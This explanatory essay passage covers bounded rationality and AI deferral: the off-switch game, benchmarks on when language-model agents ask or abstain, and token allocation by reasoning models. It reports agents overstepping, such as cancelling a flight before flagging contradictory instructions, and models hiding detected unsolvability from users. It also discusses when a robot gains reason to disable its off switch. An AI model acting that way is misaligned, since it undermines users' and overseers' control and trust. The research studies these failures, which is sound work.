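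An agent has less reason to wait as it becomes more certain or the human becomes less reliable. If the engineer chooses wrongly a fraction *e* of the time, waiting is worth 2.8 − 4.6*e*, so the assistant should still wait unless she errs in more than about 39% of cases. If the assistant is 95% sure that the exchange is good for her, signing is worth 3.5 and waiting is worth 3.8 − 4.1*e*, so an error rate of just over 7% removes its reason to wait. If it is completely certain, any chance of error does so.

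Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a more realistic model in which people err mostly when little is at stake. If the robot's belief about the action's worth follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², its incentive to wait is

Δ = σ² × E[π′] − |μ| × P(*C*)

E[π′] is how strongly the human's willingness to allow the action responds to the action's true worth, and P(*C*) is the probability that she overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is the benefit of her knowledge, and the second is what the robot would expect to lose if she overruled it at random. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) drops the assumption of a normal distribution and covers any beliefs the robot might have about the action's worth and the human's irrationality. The robot's choice depends on only five statistics of those beliefs.

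Sometimes an agent should not defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not let the child switch it off. But a robot could mistakenly apply the same reasoning to a competent adult. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) explains that a robot has less incentive to defer if it is too certain what a person wants and believes the person is irrational.

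A designer cannot solve this by making the robot as uncertain as possible. In simulations, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence. A robot more uncertain than that deferred more readily but achieved less, and the loss was greater when it had more actions to choose from. They also assume that the robot can learn what the human wants only from her choice. If it had another source of information, it might have reason to disable the switch, find out more and then decide for itself.

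A person can also be a poor safeguard because she isn't paying attention. Karlan and Allen (2022), in *Engineered wisdom for learning machines*, describe the Uber test car that killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. The car's software never recognised her as a pedestrian, and the employee who was supposed to take over had mostly been looking at her phone and tried to swerve too late. Deferral works only if the agent notices that it needs help and the other person is ready to give it.

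The game also leaves out the engineer's right to decide. In the model, an assistant that knew for certain what was good for her would gain nothing by asking. Most people would still object if the assistant signed away her pension without permission, even if she ended up better off. A designer could add a term to the utility function for decisions she makes herself, but would have to judge how much weight to give it.

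### Do language models ask when they should?

Suppose a vet prescribes a dog 5 milligrams of prednisone per kilogram, and someone asks a chatbot how much to give. The chatbot needs to know the dog's weight. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on more than 35,000 questions from 20 datasets, including many with missing details, false premises or no known answer. A model could pass these by asking for the missing detail, expressing uncertainty or saying it didn't know.

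Two reasoning models abstained 24% less on average than the ordinary models they were built on, even in mathematics and science. Raising one model's reasoning limit in steps from 512 to 4,096 tokens helped it solve more problems but did not make it better at abstaining, and on one dataset made it worse. The model's reasoning traces often contained doubts before a confident final answer, and sometimes it made up the missing detail. More computation could not have helped it answer the question about the dog, because the question did not give the dog's weight.

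These models are now old, but a study of newer ones found similar results. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) tested six models that could control a robot, using 6,069 instructions, each paired with a picture. The models abstained on 41.3% of instructions that mentioned an object missing from the picture, but on only 2.6% of those where it was unclear which object the person meant. In the GPT-5.4 family, more reasoning effort led to less abstention. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) suggests that the problem is partly a failure to report, since reasoning models detected internally that a problem had no solution but did not tell the user.

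The threshold rule also requires an agent to be more cautious when errors are more harmful. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested this by telling models that a right answer earned 1 point, an abstention earned 0, and a wrong answer lost *k* points, with *k* between 0.1 and 100. Because the models had no adviser to ask, they should have answered only when their confidence was at least *k*/(1 + *k*), which is 50% for a penalty of 1 and about 99% for a penalty of 100. The models answered almost every question, whatever the penalty.

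Wang and colleagues then applied the threshold themselves, using the confidence that each model reported. On a set of very hard questions with penalties of 10 or more, this raised GPT-5-mini's average score, scaled for the size of the penalty, from −0.54 to −0.09. They conclude that models have useful information about their own uncertainty but fail to act on it. The models were also overconfident. Even with the threshold applied, all ten scored below the zero they could have earned by never answering. Gemini 3 Flash, for example, reported an average confidence of 89% on these questions, far above its accuracy.

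A model that often abstains is not necessarily following the rule either. Moon tested 12 versions of small open models, which were told to answer only above a stated confidence. With the threshold at 75%, adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. But with that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered the rate by less than one percentage point, when it should have increased it. The models were responding to the explicit option to abstain and ignoring the threshold.

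Larger models do somewhat better. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) tested a choice close to the assistant's choice between acting and asking. Models answered 1,000 multiple-choice questions and were told to pick an extra option, help from an all-knowing model, whenever their confidence fell below a stated threshold. According to Moon's summary of this work, models asked for help more often as the threshold rose, but GPT-4o asked on 47% of questions even when the threshold was only 10%. A model's confidence can therefore influence whether it asks for help even if it doesn't apply the right threshold.

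### Agents at work

Agents that use tools often discover what they don't know only after starting a task. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) removed or obscured three to five essential details in each of 300 coding and database tasks. One task was to count "quick pit stops", with no definition of "quick". The agent could ask a simulated colleague questions, but the colleague revealed a detail only if asked about it. The table shows the share of tasks that each model solved in at least one of three attempts.

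| Model | Database, told everything | Database, had to ask | Coding, told everything | Coding, had to ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 67.3% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 67.3% | 1.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 84.7% | 5.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 69.1% | 9.4% |

The drop is partly due to the design, because an agent fails a task if it misses a single detail. An agent that found each of four details with 80% probability would find all four only 41% of the time. But the models found well under 80% of the details. Claude Opus 4.6, the best at asking on the database tasks, found 61% of the missing details there, and 54% of its questions were relevant. The two GPT models found less than a quarter of the details on those tasks because they rarely asked. When Trinh and colleagues trained a smaller model with rewards for asking relevant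 questions and finding the missing details, it solved more tasks, and the improvement carried over from one kind of task to the other.

*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents can tell when to act and when to hold back, using 263 pairs of tasks in simulated workplaces. The tasks in each pair were the same except for one change that made it wrong to proceed, such as a missing detail or two records that disagreed. On average, 17 models acted correctly in 80.6% of the tasks they should have carried out, but held back in only 59.1% of those they should not have. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got both tasks right in 59.5% of pairs. Claude Opus 4.7 was almost level at 59.4%, and was the only model that was better at holding back than at acting.

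The models were no more careful when a task would change something, such as by sending an email or deleting a file, than when they only had to write a report. They correctly held back in 58.5% of the first kind of task and 61.8% of the second. Under the threshold rule, the higher *k* for tasks that change something should have made them more cautious. Seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the instructions for rebooking it contradicted each other. In 74% of failures where the problem came to light only during the task, the agent had seen the evidence and went ahead anyway.

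A model's judgement of a proposed action may also be a poor guide to what it will do. *DelegationBench* (2026) has 156 short scenarios in which a model can act, ask for permission, ask for a missing fact or refuse. For example, if a user tells an agent to clean up generated files, it can reasonably move a thumbnail to the bin, where it stays recoverable for 30 days, but should check before deleting it permanently. Every model asked less often when working with real tools than when only judging whether an action was acceptable. The researchers also wrote a simple keyword rule that agreed with human judges more often than eight of the ten models did. But the rule gave different decisions in only 9 of 48 pairs of scenarios that differed in one important feature, so a system can agree with people on most cases without responding to important differences between them.

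Benchmarks like these contain far more traps than ordinary work. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on 500,000 sessions with Claude Code, its coding agent. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. It most often stopped to offer the user a choice between approaches (35% of stops), and 11% of stops were to get approval before acting. In a separate sample of almost a million actions by agents built on Claude, only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible. These figures are encouraging, but complex tasks also give more cause for doubt, so asking more questions on them does not mean the agent asked enough. Anthropic warns that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions.

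Newer models have since replaced those in the table and the top performers in Liu and colleagues' tests, and may do better. But the results suggest that companies should test deferral separately from ability, because across the 17 models, success at a task did not predict success at recognising when to leave its twin alone.

### Is it wise to rely on someone else?

Karlan and Allen argue that practical wisdom requires broad knowledge and enough awareness of one's own limits to form a sensible strategy for dealing with them. Deferral is one such strategy, but under the threshold rule, an agent should often act while still unsure. When *k* is 1 and the assistant is 90% confident, acting alone is worth 0.80 and asking is worth 0.76, so it should not ask, even though one in ten such answers will be wrong.

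In *Practical Unintelligence and the Vices*, the philosopher Daniel Russell argues that a person with good aims can still fall short of virtue by deliberating badly about how to achieve them. He recommends habits of thought for responsibly managing unavoidable uncertainty. The same responsibility plausibly extends to ignorance that a person could remove but that isn't worth removing. She can act in ways that reduce the harm it might do. Suppose the assistant could pay 0.05 for the right to cancel an order, so that a wrong choice would lose nothing more. At 90% confidence, the cancellable order is worth 0.9 − 0.05 = 0.85, which is better than either asking or placing an ordinary order, even though the assistant knows no more than before.

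Deferring about what is right is more controversial than deferring about pensions. In Book VI of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle asks why someone who wants to act well should not just obey people with practical wisdom, since people who want to be healthy do not study medicine. He replies that practical wisdom is worth having for its own sake, and that a person acts virtuously only if she chooses the act herself and for what it is. Yet in the same book he advises people to attend to the unproved opinions of the old and experienced as much as to proofs, because experience has taught them to see correctly.

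Modern philosophers divide along similar lines. In 2009 Alison Hills described Eleanor, who wonders whether eating meat is wrong and takes a reliable friend's word that it is, instead of thinking it through. Hills allows that Eleanor may now know that eating meat is wrong, but she does not understand why, so she cannot give the reasons or apply them to a new case. Hills thinks this understanding is central to being a good person. David Enoch replied in 2014 that if someone else is more likely to be right about a moral question, a person who insists on judging for herself puts other people at greater risk of being wronged.

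Both arguments apply to the physician who suspects that her colleague is drunk. If she has two minutes before he operates and a wiser friend on the phone, Enoch's argument is stronger, since the patient bears the risk of her mistake. But if she phones that friend about every dilemma for twenty years and never asks for his reasons, Hills is right that she has not become wise, however well she has acted. Bounded optimality is a measure of conduct alone, so she would score as highly as someone who understood the reasons and acted in the same way at the same times. Her lack of understanding would affect her score only when she had to decide without her friend.

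To apply the threshold rule, an agent also needs to know how reliable the adviser is. The engineer could check her brother's record on pensions, because forms and fund values eventually show who was right. Nobody has a list of correct answers to moral questions, so the physician has to judge her friend's reliability partly by whether his advice seems right to her. She therefore needs some moral judgement before she can make good use of his advice.

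## Does deciding how to think lead to an endless regress?

An agent that works out how long to think spends time doing so. It then seems to need to decide whether working that out is worthwhile, then whether to make that decision, and so on. The regress is endless only if every decision about thinking has to rest on an earlier one. An agent can avoid it by following a good rule for thinking without first working the rule out, but that leaves the question of where the rule comes from.

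Thorstad's *Two paradoxes of bounded rationality* (2022) describes the regress as a series of ever larger decision problems. For the engineer, the smallest problem is whether to sign the pension papers. She can also choose how to decide, by reading for ten minutes, reading all evening or ringing her brother, so a fuller description of her problem includes those options. It should then also include ways of choosing among them, and there is no obvious place to stop. Each description is more complete than the last but harder for a tired person to work through in an evening.

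Ortega, Braun and colleagues (2015), in *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, put the same point in symbols. A perfectly rational agent looks for the plan π with the highest utility U(π). If evaluating a plan has a cost C(π), the agent should instead look for the highest value of

U′(π) = U(π) − C(π)

But this is again a search for the plan that maximises some function, and the formula leaves out the thought needed to evaluate U′. Subtracting a penalty for that thought produces a third function with the same defect.

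The engineer would be stuck even if her infinite series of decisions took a finite amount of time. Suppose she reads for 60 minutes, and each higher decision takes a tenth as long as the one below it. The total is 60 + 6 + 0.6 + … = 66⅔ minutes, but she can't begin, because each decision has to come after the one above it and there is no highest one. Ortega and colleagues also point out that the problem of how to think is typically harder than the original problem, so the times would grow instead of shrinking. *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems* supports this with proofs that three such problems are computationally hard. One is how to divide limited time among several programs whose answers improve the longer they run.

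A related puzzle is that sensible thinking can lead to a choice that looks foolish. In Thorstad's example, someone booking a hotel for a conference decides to take the first room that costs less than $150, is within five miles, has three stars and offers breakfast. This is a reasonable way to save effort, but she rejects an excellent $100 room because it is six miles away, and later books a barely adequate one near the top of her price range. The economist Frank Knight accepted the paradox in 1921, writing that "the rational thing to do is to be irrational" when deliberation is not worth the effort.

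### Someone has to find the program

Bounded optimality avoids the regress by ranking whole programs by their results. If the best program for the engineer allows five minutes for each small purchase, she can follow it without calculating that five minutes is right. Russell and Subramanian doubt that the difficulty can be resolved within a single decision. An agent that looks only at tonight's problem cannot justify settling for a second-best line of thought, but a designer can justify it by showing that the program does well over a lifetime of problems.

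The program still has to be found. *Metareasoning in uncertain environments* (2024) observes that researchers usually describe the ideal way of thinking and neglect how an agent arrives at it, whether through evolution, childhood development or its own efforts. A human designer also has limited time and must decide how long to search.

A designer can use the results of one search for many decisions. If the engineer spends two hours devising rules for small purchases, and the rules save her 20 minutes each time, she breaks even after six purchases. She may have misjudged how long to spend on the rules, but that mistake wastes an hour or so, once. The regress remains in principle, but it does little harm. She will choose a pension only once, however, so she cannot recover the time spent devising a rule for it. She does better to borrow a rule that other people have tested on their own pensions.

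Ortega and colleagues propose another way to avoid the regress, in which the agent ignores the cost of thinking. It keeps improving its answer until something interrupts it, then acts on the best answer so far. It appears to an observer to have balanced quality against effort, although it only pursued quality. This suits a mail sorter, which has to act when the next letter arrives, but it would not have helped the engineer with her printers, because nobody interrupted her for three hours.

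### Three ways to judge a limited agent

Thorstad compares three answers to both puzzles. One is to weaken the standard, so that an act is rational if it is good enough. If only the best vinegar in the shop would do, a shopper would have to spend half an hour choosing it or risk acting wrongly. The principle that "ought implies can" supports this answer, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents* discusses that principle as a possible limit on what we can demand of a person. The philosopher Jon Elster applied the idea of "good enough" to the regress, suggesting that at some level the agent should decide to stop deliberating and take a satisfactory option.

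Thorstad objects that this assumes what it needs to show. A satisficer has to set a threshold, choose the order in which to consider options and decide when to adjust the threshold, and she could deliberate about all of these. Weakening the standard to "good enough" also excuses too much. People who learn that they booked the wrong room usually wish they had booked the other one, rather than defending their choice as good enough.

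The second answer, which Thorstad calls indirection, is to judge an act by the deliberation behind it. Herbert Simon took this view, and most theorists of bounded rationality have followed him. The hotel booking is then rational because a sensible method led to it, and the paradox disappears. Some economists extend this approach to the regress by trying to prove that the series of ever larger problems settles on one answer. But in one such result, by Philippe Mongin, a solution exists only if the agent's way of deliberating leads to the same act whatever the world is like, which would make the deliberation useless.

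Thorstad's main objection to indirection uses a familiar puzzle. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. Many intelligent people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Suppose someone's first answers to such questions are right 95% of the time, a wrong answer loses her £1, and she values the effort of checking at 10p. Not checking loses her 5p on average, so she is right not to check. If she then bets on 10 cents, indirection has to call the bet rational. Thorstad would say instead that she managed her thinking well but reasoned badly and made a bad bet. A defender of indirection could call the bet unlucky, but that describes it poorly, because she could have found the mistake from the question alone.

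Thorstad's own answer, level separation, is to judge the method of choosing and the choice itself each by its own results. Satisficing is a rational way to choose a hotel if no other method has higher expected utility once effort is included. Booking a particular room is rational only if no other room has higher expected utility. The traveller therefore used a rational method and made an irrational booking, and Knight's paradox came from giving both a single verdict.

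Thorstad describes a mother who is so busy with work, food and her children's education that she gives little thought to a loan, borrows too much and loses the family's home. Taking the loan was a mistake, but she may have divided her attention as well as anyone could. Anyone who thinks people deserve help unless their own irrational choices caused their loss must decide whether to judge her by the loan or by how she divided her attention.

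On the regress, Thorstad says that a person faces only those problems in which she has real options, probably those at the first few levels. At the twelfth level, the right choice may be to do nothing. A person also doesn't have to deliberate about a problem to solve it well. People steer much of their thinking by feelings, such as the sense that an answer is right or that they have missed something. So the engineer could stop reading at the right moment because she felt she had understood the papers, without calculating anything.

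In a symposium that Syndicate published on Thorstad's later book, *Inquiry under Bounds*, the philosopher Z Quanbeck objects that this standard is too demanding. If a person must always think about whatever would do the most good, reading celebrity gossip is irrational, and so is most of the thinking people do. Thorstad replies that any theory that requires choosing the best option has this difficulty, and that people can often find a good option even when they cannot identify the best. In the same symposium, Jeremy Shipley worries that if acts and general principles are each judged by their own results, the best act will sometimes break the best principle, and asks whether this tension is "a feature or a bug".

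Level separation is partly a flaw for an agent that has to act. By the time the traveller knows that she passed up a better room, she has done the searching that her method was meant to spare her. Only a judgement about her method can guide her in advance. Level separation gives good reasons to think that each level has a right answer, but it doesn't provide a way to find that answer without much thought.

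### Learning a cheap approximation

Callaway and colleagues designed Bayesian metalevel policy search, a method that uses practice to find a rule that takes little computation to apply. The exact value of a computation is usually too hard to calculate. But if thinking generally improves decisions, the benefit of starting a train of thought is at least the benefit of performing a single computation and then acting, which is all that a myopic policy considers, and at most the benefit of perfect information. Both bounds are easier to calculate or estimate.

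The upper figure can be far too high when there are many unknowns, since the agent may need to learn about only a few of them. The method therefore adds the benefit of perfect information about just those unknowns that the computation concerns, such as the damage to one city. It combines these features in a weighted sum:

estimated value = *w*₁ × benefit of one computation + *w*₂ × benefit of knowing everything + *w*₃ × benefit of knowing everything relevant − *w*₄ × cost

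The first three weights lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. The fourth is at least 1, and can be larger because one computation may lead to others that also use resources. The agent performs the computation with the highest estimate, and stops when no estimate is above zero.

In the example of the robot choosing between a corridor and a shortcut, the only unknown is the shortcut's success rate, so the third feature is the same as the second and drops out. The table uses weights of 0.6 on one computation, 0.4 on perfect information and 1 on the penalty of 0.01 per simulation.

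| Results so far | Benefit of one simulation | Benefit of perfect information | Estimated value | Rule | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 success | 0 | 0.042 | 0.007 | Simulate | Simulate |
| 2 successes | 0 | 0.016 | −0.004 | Stop | Stop |
| 1 success, 1 failure | 0.050 | 0.094 | 0.058 | Simulate | Simulate |
| 3 successes, 1 failure | 0 | 0.021 | −0.002 | Stop | Stop |
| 3 successes, 2 failures | 0 | 0.042 | 0.007 | Simulate | Stop |

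The myopic policy stops after one success, but the weighted rule continues because there is still enough to learn. The weighted rule also continues after three successes and two failures, when it should stop, but the robot rarely reaches that point. The rule scores 0.576 on average, compared with 0.577 for the best policy and 0.573 for the myopic one.

In practice, a program finds the weights by trial. It picks a set of weights, uses the resulting rule to make thousands of simulated decisions and records the average score. It then predicts from all the scores so far which weights are likely to do well, and tries those next. This method, called Bayesian optimisation, works quickly here because there are only three free numbers to adjust.

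Callaway and colleagues first tested the method on a stopping task. The agent had to predict one of two outcomes, such as whether a share price would rise or fall, and gained 1 if right and lost 1 if wrong. Before predicting, it could perform up to 29 computations, each of which gave it one piece of uncertain evidence. The program tried 500 sets of weights on 2,500 decisions each. The learned rule scored at most 5.19% below the optimum, with the largest gap when the penalty per computation was smallest. It beat the myopic policy by 20.3% on average across the settings in which more than one computation was worthwhile.

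A separate analysis of the same task showed why the weights have to be learned for each setting. When the penalty for each computation was 0.001, the benefit of perfect information was the more useful guide to the true value of thinking. At a penalty of 0.1, the myopic benefit minus the penalty equalled the true value, because a second computation was hardly ever worth doing.

The method also reached 99.1% of the optimal score when the agent had to choose which of two to five options to examine. The learned rule scored 0.65, while a general-purpose neural network trained on far more practice decisions scored 0.58. The advantage came largely from the features, which the researchers had worked out from the theory. The agent learned the weights on those features through practice, but the researchers had already done much of the work of deciding how it should think.

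### Counting the overhead

These scores don't include the time the agent takes to apply the rule. Callaway and colleagues included that time in their tornado example, giving the emergency manager 24 hours to decide. The penalty is 1 for evacuating a city and 20 for failing to evacuate one that the tornado hits hard.

Each city starts with a 10% probability of serious damage, so leaving people there has an expected loss of 2, and the manager should evacuate unless she learns more. One reassuring simulation lowers the probability to 5%, which makes evacuating and staying equally good. A second lowers it to 3.3%, and she should then let people stay. A myopic policy would therefore assign no value to the first simulation.

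The learned rule took one to three milliseconds to choose each simulation, but the researchers counted 3.6 seconds to be cautious. If a simulation takes 15 minutes, the manager can run 96 without the rule and 95 with it. The rule more than made up for the time it used at every simulation length they tried, from 15 minutes to 16 hours, and it helped more with 30 cities than with 10. However, they compared it with a weak alternative, which was to divide the simulations equally among the cities. They also left out the time spent training the rule, which is fair only if the manager uses it for many storms.

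The researchers then made the simulations unrealistically fast, so that choosing which one to run took a significant share of the time. The rule often still did better than its rival when it could run only half as many simulations. It stopped being worthwhile once running a simulation took much less time than choosing one.

Chuprov, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, turn this accounting into a general standard for AI systems that monitor and steer their own computation. They would have designers minimise

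average error + α × cost of the methods used + β × overhead of the controller

The controller chooses a method for each problem, and α and β set how much the two kinds of resource use matter. Suppose a thorough method uses 10 units of resources and a quick one uses 1, and the quick one is good enough for 80% of problems. A controller that always chose correctly would reduce the average from 10 units per problem to 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 10 = 2.8, so it would save resources overall if its overhead were below 7.2. If the quick method were good enough for only 10% of problems, the overhead would have to be below 0.9.

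Chuprov and colleagues acknowledge that controllers make mistakes too, and that nobody has yet worked out exactly when they are worth using. The formula also has no term for the effort of designing the controller or choosing α and β. A designer has to make those choices using rough judgement that doesn't come from the formula.

### Habit, and acting without deliberating

Aristotle thought that people acquire virtues of character by practice, becoming brave by doing brave things. Learned control of thought is similar, because earlier practice lets the agent respond well without working everything out again. But Aristotle also says that practical wisdom is excellence in deliberating, and that virtuous acts come from deliberate choice. So it is hard to see how someone who acts without deliberating could be acting wisely.

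Finnigan (2015), in *Phronēsis in Aristotle*, considers whether such a person might be deliberating unconsciously, but finds no sign of this idea in Aristotle and argues that it would not explain the speed. Unless something limited what the unconscious mind considered, it would have to go through every possibility the person knew of, which should take longer than conscious thought.

A better explanation is that the person deliberated earlier. Finnigan borrows from the philosopher Michael Bratman the idea that a plan limits which options a person considers. A cyclist heading for a temple in Kyoto considers only roads that lead there, and fewer still if she also plans to stop for food. Finnigan, a vegetarian, skims past the meat dishes on a menu without having to reject them. A person's values may become detailed enough to leave only one option in a given situation, and then she simply sees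 what to do. If the engineer had decided years ago never to sign anything irreversible on the day it arrived, signing would not have been among her options that evening, and the regress would not have started.

Finnigan ultimately finds this account inadequate because it excludes too many good acts. Someone who hugs a grieving friend or makes room in a crowded lift may never have decided that this is how she should behave. Policy search can account for such acts, since a rule can become established just by working well in practice. But it does so by dropping the past choice that was supposed to make the act the person's own. The search program keeps a set of weights because they scored well, and nobody has to endorse them or be able to say why they are right.

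Policy search differs from forming good habits in other ways too. For Aristotle, good habits change what a person enjoys and wants, so a generous person comes to enjoy giving. Policy search adjusts only how the agent thinks, and leaves the utility function as the designer wrote it. It also treats the effort each computation takes as fixed, whereas *Pushing the Bounds of Bounded Optimality and Rationality* (2023) proposes that thinking can change some of the mind's limits. If so, a person who practises reading contracts may learn how many pages to read and also find that each page takes less effort.

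People also get much less practice, and their mistakes can do harm. The program that learned when to stop made 1.25 million practice decisions, and its mistakes harmed nobody. The engineer would have to learn from smaller decisions, from other people's mistakes or from her brother.

Even a person with excellent habits needs to notice when those habits don't apply. Finnigan quotes the philosopher Christine Swanton, who accepts that wise people often act spontaneously, except in new, complex and hard cases. The learned rule can respond to an unusual case only through features calculated from what the agent already believes. If the pension papers contain a kind of risk that the engineer has never imagined, her estimate of the benefit of perfect information will leave it out, and she may stop reading before she finds it if she follows the rule.

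## Do reasoning models spend their thinking where it is worth most?

Reasoning models tend to write more about hard questions than about easy ones, but when several questions share one budget, they hardly favour the ones worth most. In 2024, Charlie Snell and colleagues reported that giving a model more computation while it answers can improve its results more than making the model larger. *Do NOT Think That Much for 2+3=?* (Xingyu Chen and colleagues, 2024) reported that early reasoning models overthink easy questions. Other researchers then found that models can also underthink hard problems, dropping a promising approach too soon. *TRIAGE* (Al Nazi and Roy Dipta, 2026) cites both faults as evidence that these models cannot reliably control how much they compute.

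Researchers can measure overthinking by cutting a model off early and checking how much accuracy it loses. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) describes such a test on grade-school maths problems. With practically no limit, the open model DeepSeek-R1 wrote an average of 1,388 tokens per problem. The researchers then stopped it at limits between 64 and 1,024 tokens and made it answer from what it had written so far. They could cut the tokens by nearly half without a substantial loss of accuracy.

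Whether the other half was wasted depends on the stakes. If spending 700 extra tokens on each answer corrects one answer in a hundred, each additional correct answer takes 70,000 tokens. That would be unreasonable for homework but could be worthwhile for a decision about a pension.

Longer thinking sometimes makes answers worse. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) tested models on theory-of-mind questions, which require working out what someone believes. Models with capped reasoning scored higher than models that stopped by themselves. But the best cap varied by model and benchmark. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model did best with 2,000 tokens on one benchmark and 1,000 on another, while a smaller Qwen model did best with 1,000 on the first. A designer can find the best cap by comparing scores afterwards, but a model has to decide when to stop without knowing its score.

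### One budget for a whole exam

An agent with one question only has to decide when to stop thinking. If it has several, each token it uses on one is unavailable for the others, just as the printers took up the evening that the engineer needed for her pension.

Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Hard, Not Smart*, tested this with exams of 5, 10 or 20 competition maths problems. At the start, the researchers show a model every question, its point value and the total number of reasoning tokens available, and ask it to score as many points as possible. The model can take the questions in any order, skip some and return to others. When the reasoning ends, the researchers ask for the answers in a separate step that doesn't count towards the token budget.

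Suppose a model has 6,000 tokens for an exam with three questions. The first is worth 2 points and needs 5,000 tokens, the second is worth 8 and needs 2,000, and the third is worth 6 and needs 3,000. If the model answers the questions in order, it solves the first, runs out of tokens during the second and scores 2. If it skips the first question, it solves the other two and scores 14.

Fan and colleagues tested seven models. Five were small enough to run on the researchers' own machines: two trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, and three sizes of Qwen3. The other two were the Flash and Pro previews of DeepSeek-V4. They estimated the effort on each question by counting the tokens between one question number and the next in the reasoning trace. The table shows average correlations, which run from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relationship.

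| | 5 questions | 10 questions | 20 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effort and position in the exam | −0.17 | −0.38 | −0.48 |
| Effort and difficulty | 0.33 | 0.26 | 0.11 |
| Effort and points | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.11 |
| Order of working and position | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.69 |

The models mostly answered the questions in order, and the longer the exam, the larger the share of their effort that went to the early questions. They wrote more on hard questions than on easy ones, but this difference shrank in longer exams. Fan and colleagues take this to mean that a model keeps working on a hard question for as long as it has tokens left, rather than deciding in advance that the question deserves more thought.

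If the token budget covered every question, even an ideal model would show no correlation between points and tokens, because a question worth 15 points doesn't need more tokens than an equally hard one worth 3. The correlation of zero in the five-question exams, where the smaller models worked on 80% of the questions, is therefore not strong evidence that they allocated tokens badly. In the twenty-question exams they worked on only 40%, so points should have strongly affected which questions got any tokens, and a correlation of 0.11 is very low.

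DeepSeek-V4 Flash, a stronger model, reached even fewer questions. It worked on an average of 4.5 out of 10 questions and 4.7 out of 20, and it spent no tokens on 69% of the questions in the longest exams.

Reaching only a few questions would do little harm if they were the ones most worth answering. To check whether they were, the researchers treated each exam as a knapsack problem, where the goal is to pack the most valuable load that a bag will hold. They had each model attempt every question separately with up to 40,960 tokens, then divided the question's points by the tokens used. Questions that the model still got wrong counted as worth nothing. A sensible strategy would be to start with the questions that offer the most points per token.

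In exams of ten questions with randomly assigned points, the questions that models worked on overlapped 59% with the best ones by this measure, the same as chance. They overlapped 76% with the questions nearest the top of the exam. Models spent about a third of all tokens on questions that the same model had failed with the larger budget.

The 59% may slightly understate the models' judgement, because each estimate came from a single attempt and the number of tokens a model needs can vary between attempts. These exams also put the easiest questions first, so a model that started at the top should have done slightly better than chance. It didn't, which suggests the measure is noisy. But noise in the estimates can't explain why a question's position mattered so much more than its points, which were printed beside it.

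### Better instructions and a different order

The models might have ignored the points because nobody told them to plan. Another version of the instructions told them that questions could differ in difficulty and in how much reasoning they needed, and to plan their token use wisely. On the longest exams, the five smaller models then worked on 54% of the questions instead of 40%. But the correlation between effort and points fell from 0.16 to 0.08, and they followed the printed order almost as closely as before. The models had spread their tokens more evenly without directing them to questions worth more points. A hint that they could skip questions helped less, and a hint to recheck their answers did not help.

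Fan and colleagues then gave the easiest questions the most points, so the best approach was obvious to anyone who could recognise an easy question. A model could do well by working down the page if the easy questions came first, but it had to start near the end if the hard ones did. The two DeepSeek-V4 models still worked mostly from the top, and lost 16 to 19 percentage points of their score on average.

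Qwen3-32B is an exception that the paper's overall conclusion obscures. When the hard questions came first, it tended to begin with later ones (its working order correlated at −0.25 with the printed order), and it scored 40.7%, compared with 38.7% when the easy questions came first. Its choice of order probably reflected, in part, a preference for easy questions, since it also departed from the printed order when every question carried the same points. Even so, a model can sometimes find the right questions without special training in dividing a budget, and the strongest models in the study were not the best at this.

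The same pattern appeared when four of the models had to predict what short Python functions would return. The budget of 3,000 tokens was enough for about three questions. The models took the questions in almost exactly the printed order (a correlation of 0.99), and the effort they spent on a question was almost unrelated to how many points it was worth (0.02). In exams of 20 questions, they worked on fewer than a quarter. Telling them to plan made little difference, which is unsurprising with so small a budget.

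Fan and colleagues compared the models' own division of the token budget with a simple rule, under which each model solved the maths questions one at a time with an equal share of the tokens for each. With five questions, the models scored 2.6 percentage points more on average when they divided the budget themselves. With ten, the two methods were almost level, and with twenty, all seven models did worse than under equal shares, by 5 points on average. Putting twenty questions in one prompt may explain part of that loss, because a long list can distract a model even if it divides its effort well.

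### Planning the exam in advance

A model could fail such an exam because it plans badly or because it makes a good plan but doesn't follow it. Al Nazi and Roy Dipta examined only the plan. They tested 20 models from the Qwen, GPT-OSS, Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini, GLM, GPT-5 and Kimi families. Ten of the models were tested both with and without extended reasoning, which made 30 configurations.

Each model first attempted every problem separately, and the researchers recorded whether it succeeded and how many tokens it used. They then showed it about 30 of the problems together, with a budget equal to half the tokens it had used on them. The model had to list the problems it would attempt, in order, with a token allowance for each. It never carried out this plan; the researchers used their records to work out how many problems it would have solved by following it.

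They scored each plan on a scale where 0 is the average result of taking the problems in random order and 1 is the best possible result:

efficiency = (plan − random) / (best − random)

They also scored the plan in two ways. When the allowances were advisory, each problem used the tokens it had needed, and the plan continued until the budget ran out. When the allowances were binding, a problem that had needed 4,000 tokens but was allowed 3,900 scored nothing and still used up the 3,900.

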